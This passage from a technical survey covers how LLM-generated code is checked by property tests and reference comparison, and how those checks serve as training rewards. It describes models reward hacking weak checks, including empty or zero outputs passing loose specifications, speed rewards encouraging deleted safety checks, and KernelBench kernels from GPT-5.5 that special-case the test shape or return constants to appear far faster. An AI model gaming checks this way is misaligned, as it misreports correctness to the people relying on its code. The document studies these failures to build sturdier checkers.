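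*Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (Holloway, Wang et al., ICML 2026) used model-written properties to test model-written programs. Its method, X-PBT, tested solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 to HumanEval and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with additional tests. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests failed a property test. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed the held-out tests still failed a property test.

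These rates measure disagreement between programs and properties, which can come from unsound properties as well as wrong programs. They also leave out wrong programs that the properties were too weak to catch. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025), an earlier study with older models, found that the extracted properties omitted 9–13% of the constraints in the task descriptions.

A model that tests its own code may make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. For example, it may write a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year, and then a property that requires the function to do so. The function will pass on every input, including 1900, which was not a leap year. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, point out that many workflows rely on the assumption that tests are independent of the code, even when the same model wrote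 both. The assumption also matters for repair systems such as the Property-Generated Solver, which He, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*.

Holloway and colleagues checked for this bias with a round-robin evaluation, in which the models take turns writing the tests. If models favoured their own code, a model's programs would fail its own tests less often than they failed other models' tests. The comparison has to account for differences between testers, because a model that writes weak tests will pass its own programs without favouring them over others'. Holloway and colleagues concluded that self-bias did not explain the failure rates they found. Rotating the testers cannot reveal a misunderstanding that all the models share, however, because they would all write the same wrong property.

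They also audited the failures by hand and found that 26% exposed real bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. Several failures can point to the same solution, so this is not the share of reference solutions that are wrong. Held-out tests are poor at finding such bugs because their expected outputs often come from the reference solution. The usual way to remove unsound properties is to run them on a trusted program and discard those that fail, but if that program has a bug, this also discards the properties that could have exposed it.

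## What happens when property checks drive repair or training?

Property checks can help a model in three ways. In *repair*, the model receives the property its program violated and rewrites the program. In *selection*, the model writes several programs and a harness keeps one that passes the checks. In *training*, the results become a reward that changes the model's weights. A bad property can spoil one answer in repair or selection, but in training it can affect the programs the model writes afterwards. The clearest results so far are for repair.

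### Repairing a program from a violated property

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a revised version of their Property-Generated Solver in *PGS*. It works as follows:

1. One agent, the Generator, writes a program from the problem statement.
2. A second agent, the Tester, proposes five properties based on the same statement and turns them into executable assertions.
3. The Tester discards any property that contradicts the public tests, which are the few solved examples that come with the problem.
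4. A model writes 64 varied inputs.
5. The harness inserts the remaining assertions into the program and runs it on the public tests and the new inputs.
6. From the inputs that violate a property, the Tester picks the one with the fewest tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. It sends the Generator this input, the wrong output and the violated property.
7. The Generator revises the program. The cycle repeats until the program passes everything or has used up five revisions.

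If the faulty quicksort failed on both `[5, 1, 5, 9]` and `[2, 2]`, PGS would give the Generator only the second failure, where `[2, 2]` became `[2]`, and the rule that the output must keep every element. PGS picks the smallest failure it already has, whereas a shrinking tool would try to simplify that failure further.

The final program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests that neither agent sees. With Claude Sonnet 4, PGS raised the share of problems solved from 63.1% to 75.5% on LiveCodeBench and from 42.1% to 55.9% on CodeContests. Self-Debugger, the best competing method in the main comparison, reached 72.8% and 49.9%. He et al. report that PGS's bug-fix rate, the share of initially wrong programs that end up correct, was 1.4 to 1.6 times that of the strongest debugging method. The Claude results imply ratios of about 1.3 on LiveCodeBench and 1.8 on CodeContests.

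Part of the gain comes from how the feedback describes the failure. In a separate experiment, models got one chance to repair programs that had failed a public test. They saw either the input, the wrong output and the expected output, or the same failure described as a violated property. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, the input-output feedback raised the share solved from 28.1% to 32.0%, and the property feedback raised it to 36.2%.

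The properties have to be correct, though. He et al. added the components of PGS one at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on LiveCodeBench. Choosing the smallest failing input added 2.8 points, switching to properties added only 1.3, discarding properties that contradicted the public tests added 3.1, and repeating the cycle added 4.9. These gains might differ if the components were added in another order, but bad properties seem to have been cancelling much of the benefit of good ones.

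PGS relies on properties being easier to write than correct programs. On 100 LiveCodeBench problems, the same model wrote a correct program for 63 and a property that told right solutions from wrong ones for 87. On the 34 hardest problems, the figures were 11 and 26. Filtering against the public tests raised the 87 to 93. Each property was tested on particular wrong solutions, so these figures don't show that it would catch every wrong program.

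Another of the experiments suggests how many it would miss. Of the first drafts, 64.4% were correct and 25.3% returned wrong answers. After the harness inserted the assertions, only 12.6% still returned wrong answers, because the others now stopped with an assertion error. The share that passed did not change. The properties therefore caught about half of these wrong programs and apparently rejected no correct ones. That is useful in repair, where each bug caught might then be fixed, but a reward based on the same properties would give the other half of the wrong programs full credit.

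The evidence on using properties to select among candidate programs is less direct. CodeT, which ranks candidates using model-written tests, reached 70.8% on LiveCodeBench with the DeepSeek model, compared with 76.5% for PGS. But CodeT uses input-output tests rather than properties and doesn't repair anything, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well selection by properties works. Such selection also can't distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one if both pass every property.

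### Property tests in a training reward

Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, did use property tests to update a model's weights. The system teaches a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, to use an unfamiliar software library from the library's source code, without human-written examples or tests. The main part of the reward depends on how far a program gets:

| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
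| Fails to parse | 0.0 |
| Parses, but its imports fail | 0.1 |
| Stops with a runtime error | 0.3 |
| Runs, but returns nothing | 0.5 |
| Returns a value of the expected type | 0.7 |
| Passes the property tests | 1.0 |

Smaller bonuses reward concise code and, late in training, agreement with the other rollouts. The system derives the property tests from assertions in the library's source code and from its type annotations, which declare what kind of value each function takes and returns. The tests check, for instance, that an output has the right type and that repeating a call gives the same result. These properties can be very loose. One example test takes a table with the values 1, 2 and 3, keeps those above 1, and requires the result to have at most three rows. A filter that kept every row, or none, would pass.

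After training with Option-GRPO, the model solved 61.4% of the benchmark's tasks, up from 28.5%. Ordinary GRPO with the same table of rewards reached 52.7%. Both runs used the property tests, so Option-GRPO's 8.7-point lead comes from its vocabulary of reusable call sequences, a curriculum that moves from single calls to full programs, and the extra bonuses.

Property tests produced both the training rewards and these scores, so the model could have learned to pass the tests without getting better at the tasks. Kadam checked this on 132 tasks from the libraries' official tutorials by comparing each program's output with the output of the tutorial's own code. Option-GRPO solved 51.8%, ordinary GRPO 43.6% and the untrained model 21.4%, so most of the improvement was real. The property tests were least reliable on long programs. Of the trained models' programs that passed the tests, 95.4% of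 those needing a single library call matched the reference output, but only 76.6% of full programs did.

None of Kadam's experiments removes only the property tests from the reward. The closest one replaced the whole reward with a binary one, and the score fell to 34.2%, but that change also removed the partial credit and the bonuses. Option-GRPO therefore shows that a reward containing property tests can work, but not how much the tests contribute. There is little direct evidence on tested properties as a training reward. Better evidence comes from training runs in which a verifier proves the properties instead of testing them.

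### What a model learns from incomplete properties

Suppose the only property for a sorting task is that the output is in order. This program then earns full reward on every input:

```python
def sort(items):
    return []
```

The program is also less likely to fail the checks than an honest attempt, which might contain a bug. As a rough calculation, suppose 60% of honest attempts pass, one rollout in 1,000 uses a trick like this, and the trick works on every task. If each round of training scales the share of each approach by its pass rate, the odds of a rollout using the trick grow by a factor of $1/0.6$ per round, and the trick makes up more than half of all rollouts after 14 rounds. Honest attempts would normally improve during training, which would slow this growth. The trick would have no advantage if honest attempts always passed, so the risk is highest on hard tasks with weak properties.

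Also checking that the output has the same elements as the input closes this gap, provided the check counts repeats. If it compares them as sets, with `set(output) == set(items)`, the empty list fails, but the faulty quicksort still passes both checks on every input because sets ignore duplicates.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems translated into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A program earned a reward of 1 if the verifier proved that it met the specification and 0.1 if it only compiled. Programs that changed the specification or switched off verification earned 0. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, so the verifier proved over half of the programs correct against their specifications.

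Some of those specifications required almost nothing. One, for a problem about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, and the model earned full reward with `result := 0`. Another specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. That program was correct, but it gave the model no practice in solving the problem. Tan found these cases by reading the outputs for only five problems, so nobody knows how much of the gain they explain.

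Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 2,334 tasks from a wider collection for faithfulness to the problem, leaked solutions and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of them. The held-out reward on these tasks peaked at 0.247 and later fell to 0.097. The new tasks were also harder and came from other sources, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the first result was hacking.

Weak specifications are a wider problem in this kind of data. *ExVerus* (2026) found trivially true preconditions and postconditions in many synthetic verification tasks, and kept only 67 tasks after a model had voted five times on each. The problem gets worse if the model also writes the properties, because an empty specification that the verifier accepts could receive a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains a model to write specifications, gives no reward for `ensures true`, a postcondition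 that every program meets.

Incomplete properties do less harm in ordinary testing than in training. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) deliberately uses partial properties, such as the rule that the bytes a call consumes plus the bytes that remain must equal the size of the input. This rule can expose a bug in a decompression library whose developers were trying to make it work, but a model in training could satisfy it by writing code that consumes no input.

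### Do the properties pin down the function?

A set of properties determines a function if, for every valid input, exactly one output satisfies them all. We can check this by brute force on small cases. For the input `[2, 1]`, we can test all 15 lists of up to three elements that contain only 1s and 2s. A check for order alone accepts ten of them. Requiring the same length as the input leaves three: `[1, 1]`, `[1, 2]` and `[2, 2]`. Requiring the same elements, counted with repeats, leaves only `[1, 2]`. A search like this can reveal a gap but can't rule one out for larger inputs. For sorting, a proof is easy, since a list of integers has only one sorted arrangement.

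Some tasks have more than one correct output. If a problem asks for any shortest path through a graph, properties that allowed only one path would reject correct programs. The properties should accept every shortest path and nothing else.

Enumerating outputs is impractical for most tasks, so the alternative is to look for wrong programs that pass. The adversarial agent in PROBE does this by trying to write one. An easier first step would be to run a few trivial programs on every task before training, such as those returning zero, an empty list or their own input, and to inspect any task where one passes. This would have caught the cowbell problem, but not a subtler gap such as the comparison of sets.

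If a task already has a trusted specification, a verifier can compare it with one written by a model. *Re:Form* (2025) rewards a model for writing specifications at least as strong as the trusted one, meaning that they cover at least the same inputs and constrain the outputs at least as tightly. This comparison is useful for training a model to write specifications, but it can't be used on a new task that has no trusted specification.

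### All properties or a share of them?

A reward can require every property to hold or give partial credit when only some do. Suppose the sorting task has three properties and the harness tests each program on many lists of five integers between 1 and 100. About 10% of these lists contain a repeat, and fewer than 1% are already in order. To give partial credit, the harness can count either the properties that hold on every list or all the individual checks that pass.

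| Program | In order | Same length | Same elements | All-or-nothing reward | Share of properties | Share of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty quicksort | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Returns its input | under 1% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Returns an empty list | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A reward that counts the properties a program passes gives a program that does nothing twice the score of a quicksort with one small bug. Counting individual checks instead puts the quicksort well ahead, but gives it almost the same score as a correct program.

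Experiments with ordinary tests show a similar problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three small models with either an all-or-nothing reward or partial credit for the share of tests passed. Partial credit sometimes sped up early training but didn't reliably improve final results. One model solved 40.9% of problems on the first attempt with partial credit and 40.6% without it. Another solved 44.2% with it and 46.4% without it. With 16 attempts per problem, partial credit was worse in all four comparisons, by about two points. Giving more weight to hard tests, or switching to the all-or-nothing reward partway through, didn't consistently help either.

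This seems to happen because a program that passes more tests is often no closer to being correct. On one problem about multiplying the numbers in a grid, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program with a better approach but a small mistake passed none. Li and colleagues examined 392 tasks for which no rollout passed every test, and had a model compare each failed program with a correct one. In 57% of the tasks, the update reinforced at least one program with a fundamentally wrong approach and discouraged at least one that needed only a small fix.

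This result probably applies in part to properties. Some properties are much easier to satisfy than others, often by a program that does nothing, so the share of properties satisfied may be an even worse guide to progress than the share of unit tests passed. But Li and colleagues studied only unit tests, models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and training methods that compare rollouts within a group.

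A study with proved properties suggests the opposite. Ma and colleagues gave partial credit between 0 and 1 for the weighted share of proof obligations (facts the verifier must establish) that were proved. A complete proof earned a bonus of 2. They fixed the list of obligations in advance so that a model couldn't raise its share by adding trivial ones. With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model wrote verified programs for 93.5% of held-out tasks, compared with 71.0% with an all-or-nothing reward. The gap was much smaller when the model only had to supply the missing proof for a correct program: 76.7% with partial credit and 75.2% without it.

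The bonus alone can't explain the larger gap. It makes a complete proof worth far more than a partial one, but when every rollout in a group fails, it has no effect and the model learns only from the partial credit. Unproved obligations may show what is missing more clearly than failed tests do. Part of the gap may also come from a helper model that completed proofs during the programming task, since Ma and colleagues trained a separate helper for each reward.

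Partial credit also helps when some properties are wrong. In Mo and colleagues' study, an all-or-nothing reward would have rejected the original code for nearly a quarter of the methods. With partial credit, a correct program that fails one bad property out of five still scores 0.8, which is higher than most wrong programs score. However, a program with the same error as the bad property may score 1. Filtering the properties first, as PGS does, reduces this problem under either scoring rule.

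## How does comparison with a reference program work as a reward?

Several different outputs may satisfy a set of properties, so a wrong program can pass. A reference program avoids this by producing a definite output for each input, which the harness compares with the generated program's output. A tester who has Python's built-in `sorted` doesn't need to work out that sorting must keep every element and put them in order. The program that always returns an empty list fails on the first non-empty input, and the faulty quicksort fails on the first list with a repeated element. The tester still has to supply valid inputs and decide which differences matter.

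### Where references come from

Many tasks ask for a program that behaves like an existing one but improves on it in some other way, so the existing program can serve as the reference. In translation, the reference is the original program, and in optimization it is the slow version. The system in *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026) rewrites circuits to use less power and checks each rewrite against the original. *RTLREX* (2026) reconstructs readable code from a bare list of a circuit's gates and wires and uses that list as the reference. Hardware engineers may also have a software model of a circuit before they have the circuit, and *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses such models as executable specifications.

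Any existing program can also serve as the reference during training, because the purpose is practice and the result doesn't need to be a new product. Researchers can describe the program in English and have the model write it again from that description alone.

Some of these rewards use very few inputs. In *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, a model writes five inputs for each C function, and the harness runs the original function on them to get the expected outputs. A translation that fails on 10% of inputs would pass five random tests 59% of the time. Reinforcement learning with this reward alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.35% to 70.29%, and adding a learned score for the model's reasoning raised it to 71.07%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.31% on the same test without this training.

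### CodeV-R1's checker for circuits

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a much more thorough comparison in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They collected Verilog code from GitHub and had DeepSeek-V3 describe each circuit in English. For reinforcement learning, they kept about 3,100 difficult descriptions from which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written a circuit equivalent to the original. This requirement removes many descriptions that don't match their code.

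The checker works as follows:

1. It reads the reference circuit to find its *ports* (inputs and outputs) and the number of bits in each. It also finds the *clock*, a signal that alternates between 0 and 1 and sets the circuit's pace, and any *reset*, a signal that returns the circuit to its starting state. It records whether the circuit reacts when the clock rises or falls, whether a 1 or a 0 triggers the reset, and whether the reset waits for the clock.
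2. If the circuit has no memory, the checker gives the reference and the generated circuit the same 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs.
3. If the circuit has memory, the checker resets both versions at the start of each sequence and then applies random inputs while the clock changes 1,000 times, which makes 500 full cycles. It runs 100 such sequences.
4. It runs another 100 sequences with resets at random moments. For a circuit with several resets, it tests every combination that doesn't conflict.
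5. It compares the outputs after every clock change, which makes 200,000 comparisons for a typical circuit with memory.

The reward is 1 if every comparison agrees and the response presents its reasoning and answer in the required format. Otherwise it is 0, even if only one comparison in 200,000 differs.

### Why programs with memory need sequences of inputs

A counter shows why the checker needs both kinds of sequence. This one, written in Python for readability, should count from 1 to 10 and then start again at 1. A reset should also return it to 1.

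```python
class Counter:
    def __init__(self):
        self.count, self.left = 1, 9

    def tick(self, reset):
        if reset:
            self.count = 1        # should also set self.left = 9
        elif self.left == 0:
            self.count, self.left = 1, 9
        else:
            self.count += 1
            self.left -= 1
        return self.count
```

The only input at each tick is whether to reset, and a new counter handles both possible inputs correctly. It also counts correctly for any length of time if the only reset comes at the start. But if a reset comes when the count is 4, the count correctly returns to 1 while `left` stays at 6. As a result, the counter goes up to 7 and then, seven ticks after the reset, jumps back to 1 instead of reaching 8.

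Sequences with a reset only at the start can't expose this bug, however many the checker runs. If each tick has an even chance of a reset, the counter usually gives a wrong output within about 20 ticks. But the checker also needs uninterrupted sequences to test whether a counter restarts after 100, because random resets would practically never leave the 99 ticks in a row it needs to get there. Similarly, no number of 500-cycle sequences can expose a fault that appears only when a counter reaches 1,000.

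The same applies to software that remembers earlier calls, such as a cache or a database. The harness has to generate sequences of operations and apply each sequence to both programs.

### How many errors the checker misses

Zhu and colleagues compared their checker with test code written by DeepSeek-V3 and reported 96.1% fewer false fails (which they call "false negatives"). They measured these by comparing each reference with itself. DeepSeek's tests rejected 7.6% of the references and the checker rejected 0.3%, because of problems with the simulator and the random inputs. This is the easiest case for a checker because both circuits are identical, so it doesn't show how often the checker would reject a correct circuit with a different design.

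In a test of false passes, DeepSeek-V3 planted subtle errors in circuits with memory. The checker caught 65% of the errors, and DeepSeek's tests caught 40%. If these rates also held for the trained model's own circuits, the remaining learning signal would be about 65% with the checker and 32% with DeepSeek's tests, by Gupta and Joshi's formula.

However, 35% of the planted errors still passed. Some may not have changed the circuit's behaviour, but others probably needed a rare input or a long sequence to show up. The 200,000 comparisons overstate how much the checker explores, because the inputs within a sequence build on each other. By the rule of three, 100 sequences without a mismatch rule out only faults that appear in more than about 3% of sequences. Even for a circuit without memory, random inputs almost never include the one 32-bit number that might trigger an error. *EvolVE* (2026),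 a system that searches for circuit designs, tests random values along with zero, the largest possible number and alternating bits. A formal proof of equivalence would cover every input, but *VeriInteresting* (2026) notes that it takes more computation.

### What reinforcement learning added

Before reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues trained the model on about 87,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and code. This step, called *distillation*, accounts for most of the improvement. The table shows the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt.

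| Benchmark | Original model | After distillation | After reinforcement learning | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM v1.1 | 32.2% | 57.4% | 72.9% | 15.5 points |
| RTLLM v2 | 36.1% | 57.2% | 68.0% | 10.8 points |
| VerilogEval v2, from specifications | 31.3% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 3.6 points |
| VerilogEval v1, machine-written descriptions | 60.2% | 76.2% | 76.5% | 0.3 points |

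On RTLLM v1.1, the final model outperformed DeepSeek-R1, which is about 100 times larger and scored 64.8%. On VerilogEval v2, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, at 77.5%. Zhu and colleagues found that their training problems resembled RTLLM's more closely than VerilogEval v2's, and that 29% of the VerilogEval v2 problems use tables or diagrams, which their model handles poorly. Because of the cost, they did not repeat the training runs, so the smallest gains could be noise.

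The errors on VerilogEval v2 suggest that the model learned more about writing valid Verilog than about getting the logic right. Reinforcement learning reduced failed attempts by 259, and compiler errors accounted for 159 of that reduction. Failures due to resets fell from 19 to 1, which may reflect the checker's emphasis on resets, but the numbers are small.

### Credit for each output

If a circuit that adds two numbers computed the sum correctly but the carry incorrectly, CodeV-R1 would give it no reward. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) instead gives credit for each output signal separately, and trains on pairs of answers collected in advance.

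A model writes five circuits for each of 135,000 descriptions. A test harness runs them and the reference circuit on the same random inputs, and an output signal counts as correct only if it always matches the reference. The system then looks for pairs of circuits where the same signal is correct in one and wrong in the other. If that signal is the sum in an adder, for example, the system traces which lines of code the sum depends on. Training then makes the model more likely to write those lines from the first circuit and less likely to write those from the second. Lines that compute a faulty carry don't affect this update.

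On RTLLM v1.1, the original model solved 30.1% of the problems. Ordinary training on examples raised this to 48.3%, and the signal-level method raised it to 62.6%. When the preferred circuit in every pair was fully correct, the score was 57.4%. Adding pairs whose preferred circuit was partly wrong, and crediting the whole circuit, lowered it to 55.3%. The gain therefore came from crediting only the correct parts, which avoids the usual problem of partial credit also reinforcing a program's mistakes. But when all the preferred circuits were partly wrong, limiting the credit made little difference (56.6% with the limit and 56.0% without), so it is unclear how much it would help without enough correct examples.

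The method suits hardware because a circuit often computes its outputs in parallel, using code that a tool can separate by output. In an ordinary program, an early mistake may affect everything that follows.

### Rewarding speed as well as agreement

Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to speed up assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. The model gets a C program and the assembly code that the compiler GCC produced at its highest optimization level, and has to write a faster version. Each program has about nine tests. The harness runs the original program to get the expected outputs, even if that program was a wrong answer to the contest problem it came from, since the aim is to preserve its behaviour. The reward is

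$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any test fails} \\ t_{\text{old}} / t_{\text{new}} & \text{if all tests pass,} \end{cases}$$

where $t_{\text{old}}$ and $t_{\text{new}}$ are the running times of the two versions. A correct program that takes half as long earns 2, and a faster one that fails a single test earns nothing.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of programs that passed every test from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup from 1.10× to 1.46×. Most of this improvement was possible without it. When Wei and colleagues instead had the original model write eight versions of each program and trained it on the best one, 92.5% of its programs passed every test and the average speedup was 1.39×.

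Partial credit for passing some tests gave a smaller speedup of 1.38 times. But in translation, *CodePivot* (2026) got its best results from a reward with generous partial credit. Partial credit may matter less for optimization because the model starts from a working program.

A reward for speed makes gaps in the tests more dangerous. If deleting a check makes a program 10% faster but wrong on one input in a thousand, nine random tests will miss the fault 99.1% of the time. The deletion would then raise the expected reward from 1 to about 1.09. This gives the model a reason to introduce rare faults, whereas a reward for correctness alone only leaves it with little reason to fix them. On the 200 evaluation programs, the tests reached 87.3% of the branches, so a model could delete code in the remaining 12.7% without failing a test.

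Some deletions don't change a program's normal output. Compilers often add a *stack canary*, a value in memory that lets the program detect a buffer overflow and stop. Wei and colleagues analysed faster versions written by Claude Opus 4, which they had not trained on this task. They found that about a quarter of the versions that passed every test had lost this protection. Other changes were improvements, such as using a single processor instruction instead of a loop to count the 1s in a binary number.

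The speed measurement is imperfect too. In an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wei and colleagues warn that running times vary by chance and that a speedup on one machine may not carry over to another.

### What counts as equal

The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that testing against a reference assumes that the test ignores incidental behaviour. The harness therefore needs a rule for deciding which differences matter.

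Even return values can be hard to compare correctly. In Python, `1 == True` is true, so a simple comparison accepts `True` in place of the number 1. The list `[1, 2]` and the tuple `(1, 2)` are unequal, though either would do for many tasks. NaN ("not a number") is not equal to itself, so a program that returns it could fail a comparison with an exact copy of itself.

Some tasks don't specify the output for every input. One VerilogEval problem specifies a circuit's output for nine of its 16 possible inputs and allows either 0 or 1 for the other seven. This makes $2^7 = 128$ different functions correct, and comparing against one of them on all 16 inputs would reject the other 127. The harness should skip those seven inputs. A hardware description may also leave the delay unspecified. CodeV-R1 compares outputs after every clock change, so it would still fail a circuit that gives each answer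 one cycle late.

If the reference raises an exception because the task calls for one, such as when a withdrawal exceeds a bank balance, the harness should require the same type of error from the generated program, but usually not the same wording. If the reference raises an exception because the input violates a precondition, the harness should discard that input. It shouldn't count any two crashes as agreement, because the generated program might have crashed for an unrelated reason.

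Programs can also have *side effects*, which are changes they make besides returning a value. Suppose a reference sorts a list in place and the harness then passes the same list to the generated program. A program that returns its input unchanged would pass, because the reference has already sorted the list. Each program therefore needs its own copy of the input, and the harness should check whether the program changed that copy when it shouldn't have. Programs that write files need separate folders that start out identical, and the harness has to compare the resulting files. If an output contains the current time or a random number, running the reference twice can show which parts to ignore.

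Decimal numbers rarely allow an exact comparison. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 and `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6, so two correct programs can differ just because they add in a different order. This is common in GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors. The usual solution is to accept an output $a$ in place of the reference output $b$ if

$$|a - b| \le \alpha + \beta\,|b|,$$

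where $\alpha$ is an absolute tolerance and $\beta$ a relative one. By default, NumPy's `allclose` function uses $\alpha = 10^{-8}$ and $\beta = 10^{-5}$. If the correct answers are around $10^{-9}$, a program that always returns zero passes. Setting $\alpha$ to zero prevents this, but then a correct program fails if the reference returns exactly 0 and rounding makes its own result $10^{-17}$. The tolerance therefore has to suit the size of the numbers in each task.

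## How do models exploit checks on random inputs?

The best-documented exploits of checks on random inputs involve GPU kernels, because several research groups have asked models to write fast kernels and then examined how the fastest ones worked.

Most of these studies use *KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. In each of its 250 tasks, the model gets a program written in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, and has to write kernels that do the same job faster. A hundred tasks involve a single operation such as matrix multiplication, another hundred involve a chain of operations, and fifty involve a whole network. The harness runs the model's code and the PyTorch reference on the same random *tensors* (arrays of numbers), checks that the outputs match within a tolerance, and compares the running times. The tensors' values usually lie between 0 and 1.

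Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, turned this comparison into a training reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the outputs differ} \\ 0.3 + t_{\text{PyTorch}} / t_{\text{kernel}} & \text{if they match.} \end{cases}$$

A correct kernel that is as fast as PyTorch gets a reward of 1.3, while one that passes the check with a trick and appears 100 times faster gets 100.3. Suppose one of 16 rollouts uses such a trick and the other 15 are correct kernels with rewards of 1.3. GRPO gives the kernel with the trick an advantage of +3.87 and each correct kernel −0.26, so the update makes the model less likely to write the correct ones.

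### Inputs that can never expose the fault

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten benchmarks and found KernelBench tasks in which tests on random inputs reveal almost nothing about whether a kernel is correct. One task computes `relu(x-2)`, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x-2$ is negative and the right answer is always zero. A kernel that fills its output with zeros therefore passes on these inputs, however many tests are run. If the inputs instead followed a standard normal distribution, about 2.3% of the numbers would exceed 2, so a test on a tensor of 1,000 numbers would almost certainly expose the kernel.

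A second example is `mean(softmax(x))`. Softmax turns $n$ numbers into $n$ positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is $1/n$ whatever the input. A kernel that returns this constant also passes any number of tests, but unlike in the first example it is correct, so no input distribution would make it fail. The task itself is flawed, because a line of algebra solves it without a fast kernel.

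In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks in which the answer is zero for every input. In one of them, the program reduces each row to its largest value and then subtracts the mean of that single value, which always leaves zero. GPT-5.5's solutions to all three tasks returned zeros and appeared to be 34 to 235 times faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues excluded these tasks after searching all 250 references for constant outputs. The evaluation organisation METR had earlier removed tasks whose outputs varied too little between random inputs (*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, 2025). It also removed tasks whose outputs stayed between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors could decide whether a solution passed.

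Averaging can hide a mistake too. In one task, the program multiplies each entry of a table with 32,768 rows and columns by a target value for its column, then averages a simple function of the results. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that used the target for the row instead. By a rough calculation, the two averages differ by about 0.00001 on random data, far less than the tolerance of about 0.002. In a table with 32 rows and columns, the difference would be about 0.01, so the kernel would usually fail, but KernelBench never changes the size of the table. The error may have been an ordinary indexing mistake rather than a deliberate shortcut, but the reward would reinforce it either way.

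To estimate how many wrong kernels passed, Zhu and colleagues had o3-mini look for flaws in three kernels for each single-operation task and write tests that would expose them. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on kernels from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer. KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. One of the wrong kernels adds up partial results from many threads, and it reads uninitialized memory if there are more threads than numbers to process. The kernel passed because KernelBench varies the numbers in a tensor but not its shape or its layout in memory. Some of the 31 points may come from kernels that work for the task's one shape but fail for others, and whether those are wrong depends on what the task requires.

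### A kernel that returned its input

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a clearer case. One task applies ReLU to a tensor with 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, and all the test values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input unchanged if it has exactly this shape and runs a correct ReLU otherwise. The kernel passed and appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch.

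The model could find the weakness without trial and error, because KernelBench's prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, which shows their shape and range of values. The kernel handles other shapes correctly, so only a test with a negative number in a tensor of the original shape exposes the error.

Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the shapes and tested each kernel on four versions of the input:

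- the original values;
- the values multiplied by 3, which can cause overflow or larger rounding errors;
- the values multiplied by 0.01, which can expose faults near zero;
- the values multiplied by −1, which exposes kernels that handle only positive numbers.

Negating the inputs caught the most failures. The other changes to the inputs caught some ordinary bugs as well as shortcuts. One kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the values were three times larger.

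Seven models each wrote five kernels per task. In 29 of the 250 tasks (11.6%), at least one kernel passed the original test but failed a new one, and the correction to the speed comparison described below made no large difference. In another 2.4% of tasks, at least one kernel failed in the same way and the correction did make a large difference. Of the 29 tasks, 26 involved a single operation, where skipping the work is easiest. These are percentages of tasks, not of kernels.

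GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88 under the new protocol, mostly because of a correction to the PyTorch baseline rather than the detection of wrong outputs. Recent NVIDIA chips have a TF32 mode that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. KernelBench timed PyTorch with TF32 off, although users can switch it on with one line of code, so a kernel that used it would look fast without any other improvement. On chains of operations, turning TF32 on for PyTorch reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The new inputs mattered more for single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline correction lowered it to 0.90.

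The two problems would also affect training differently. A slow baseline multiplies the speed term by the same factor for every correct kernel in a group, and GRPO's normalization largely cancels that factor. But normalization does not remove the advantage that a wrong kernel gains over the correct kernels in its group when it passes the check.

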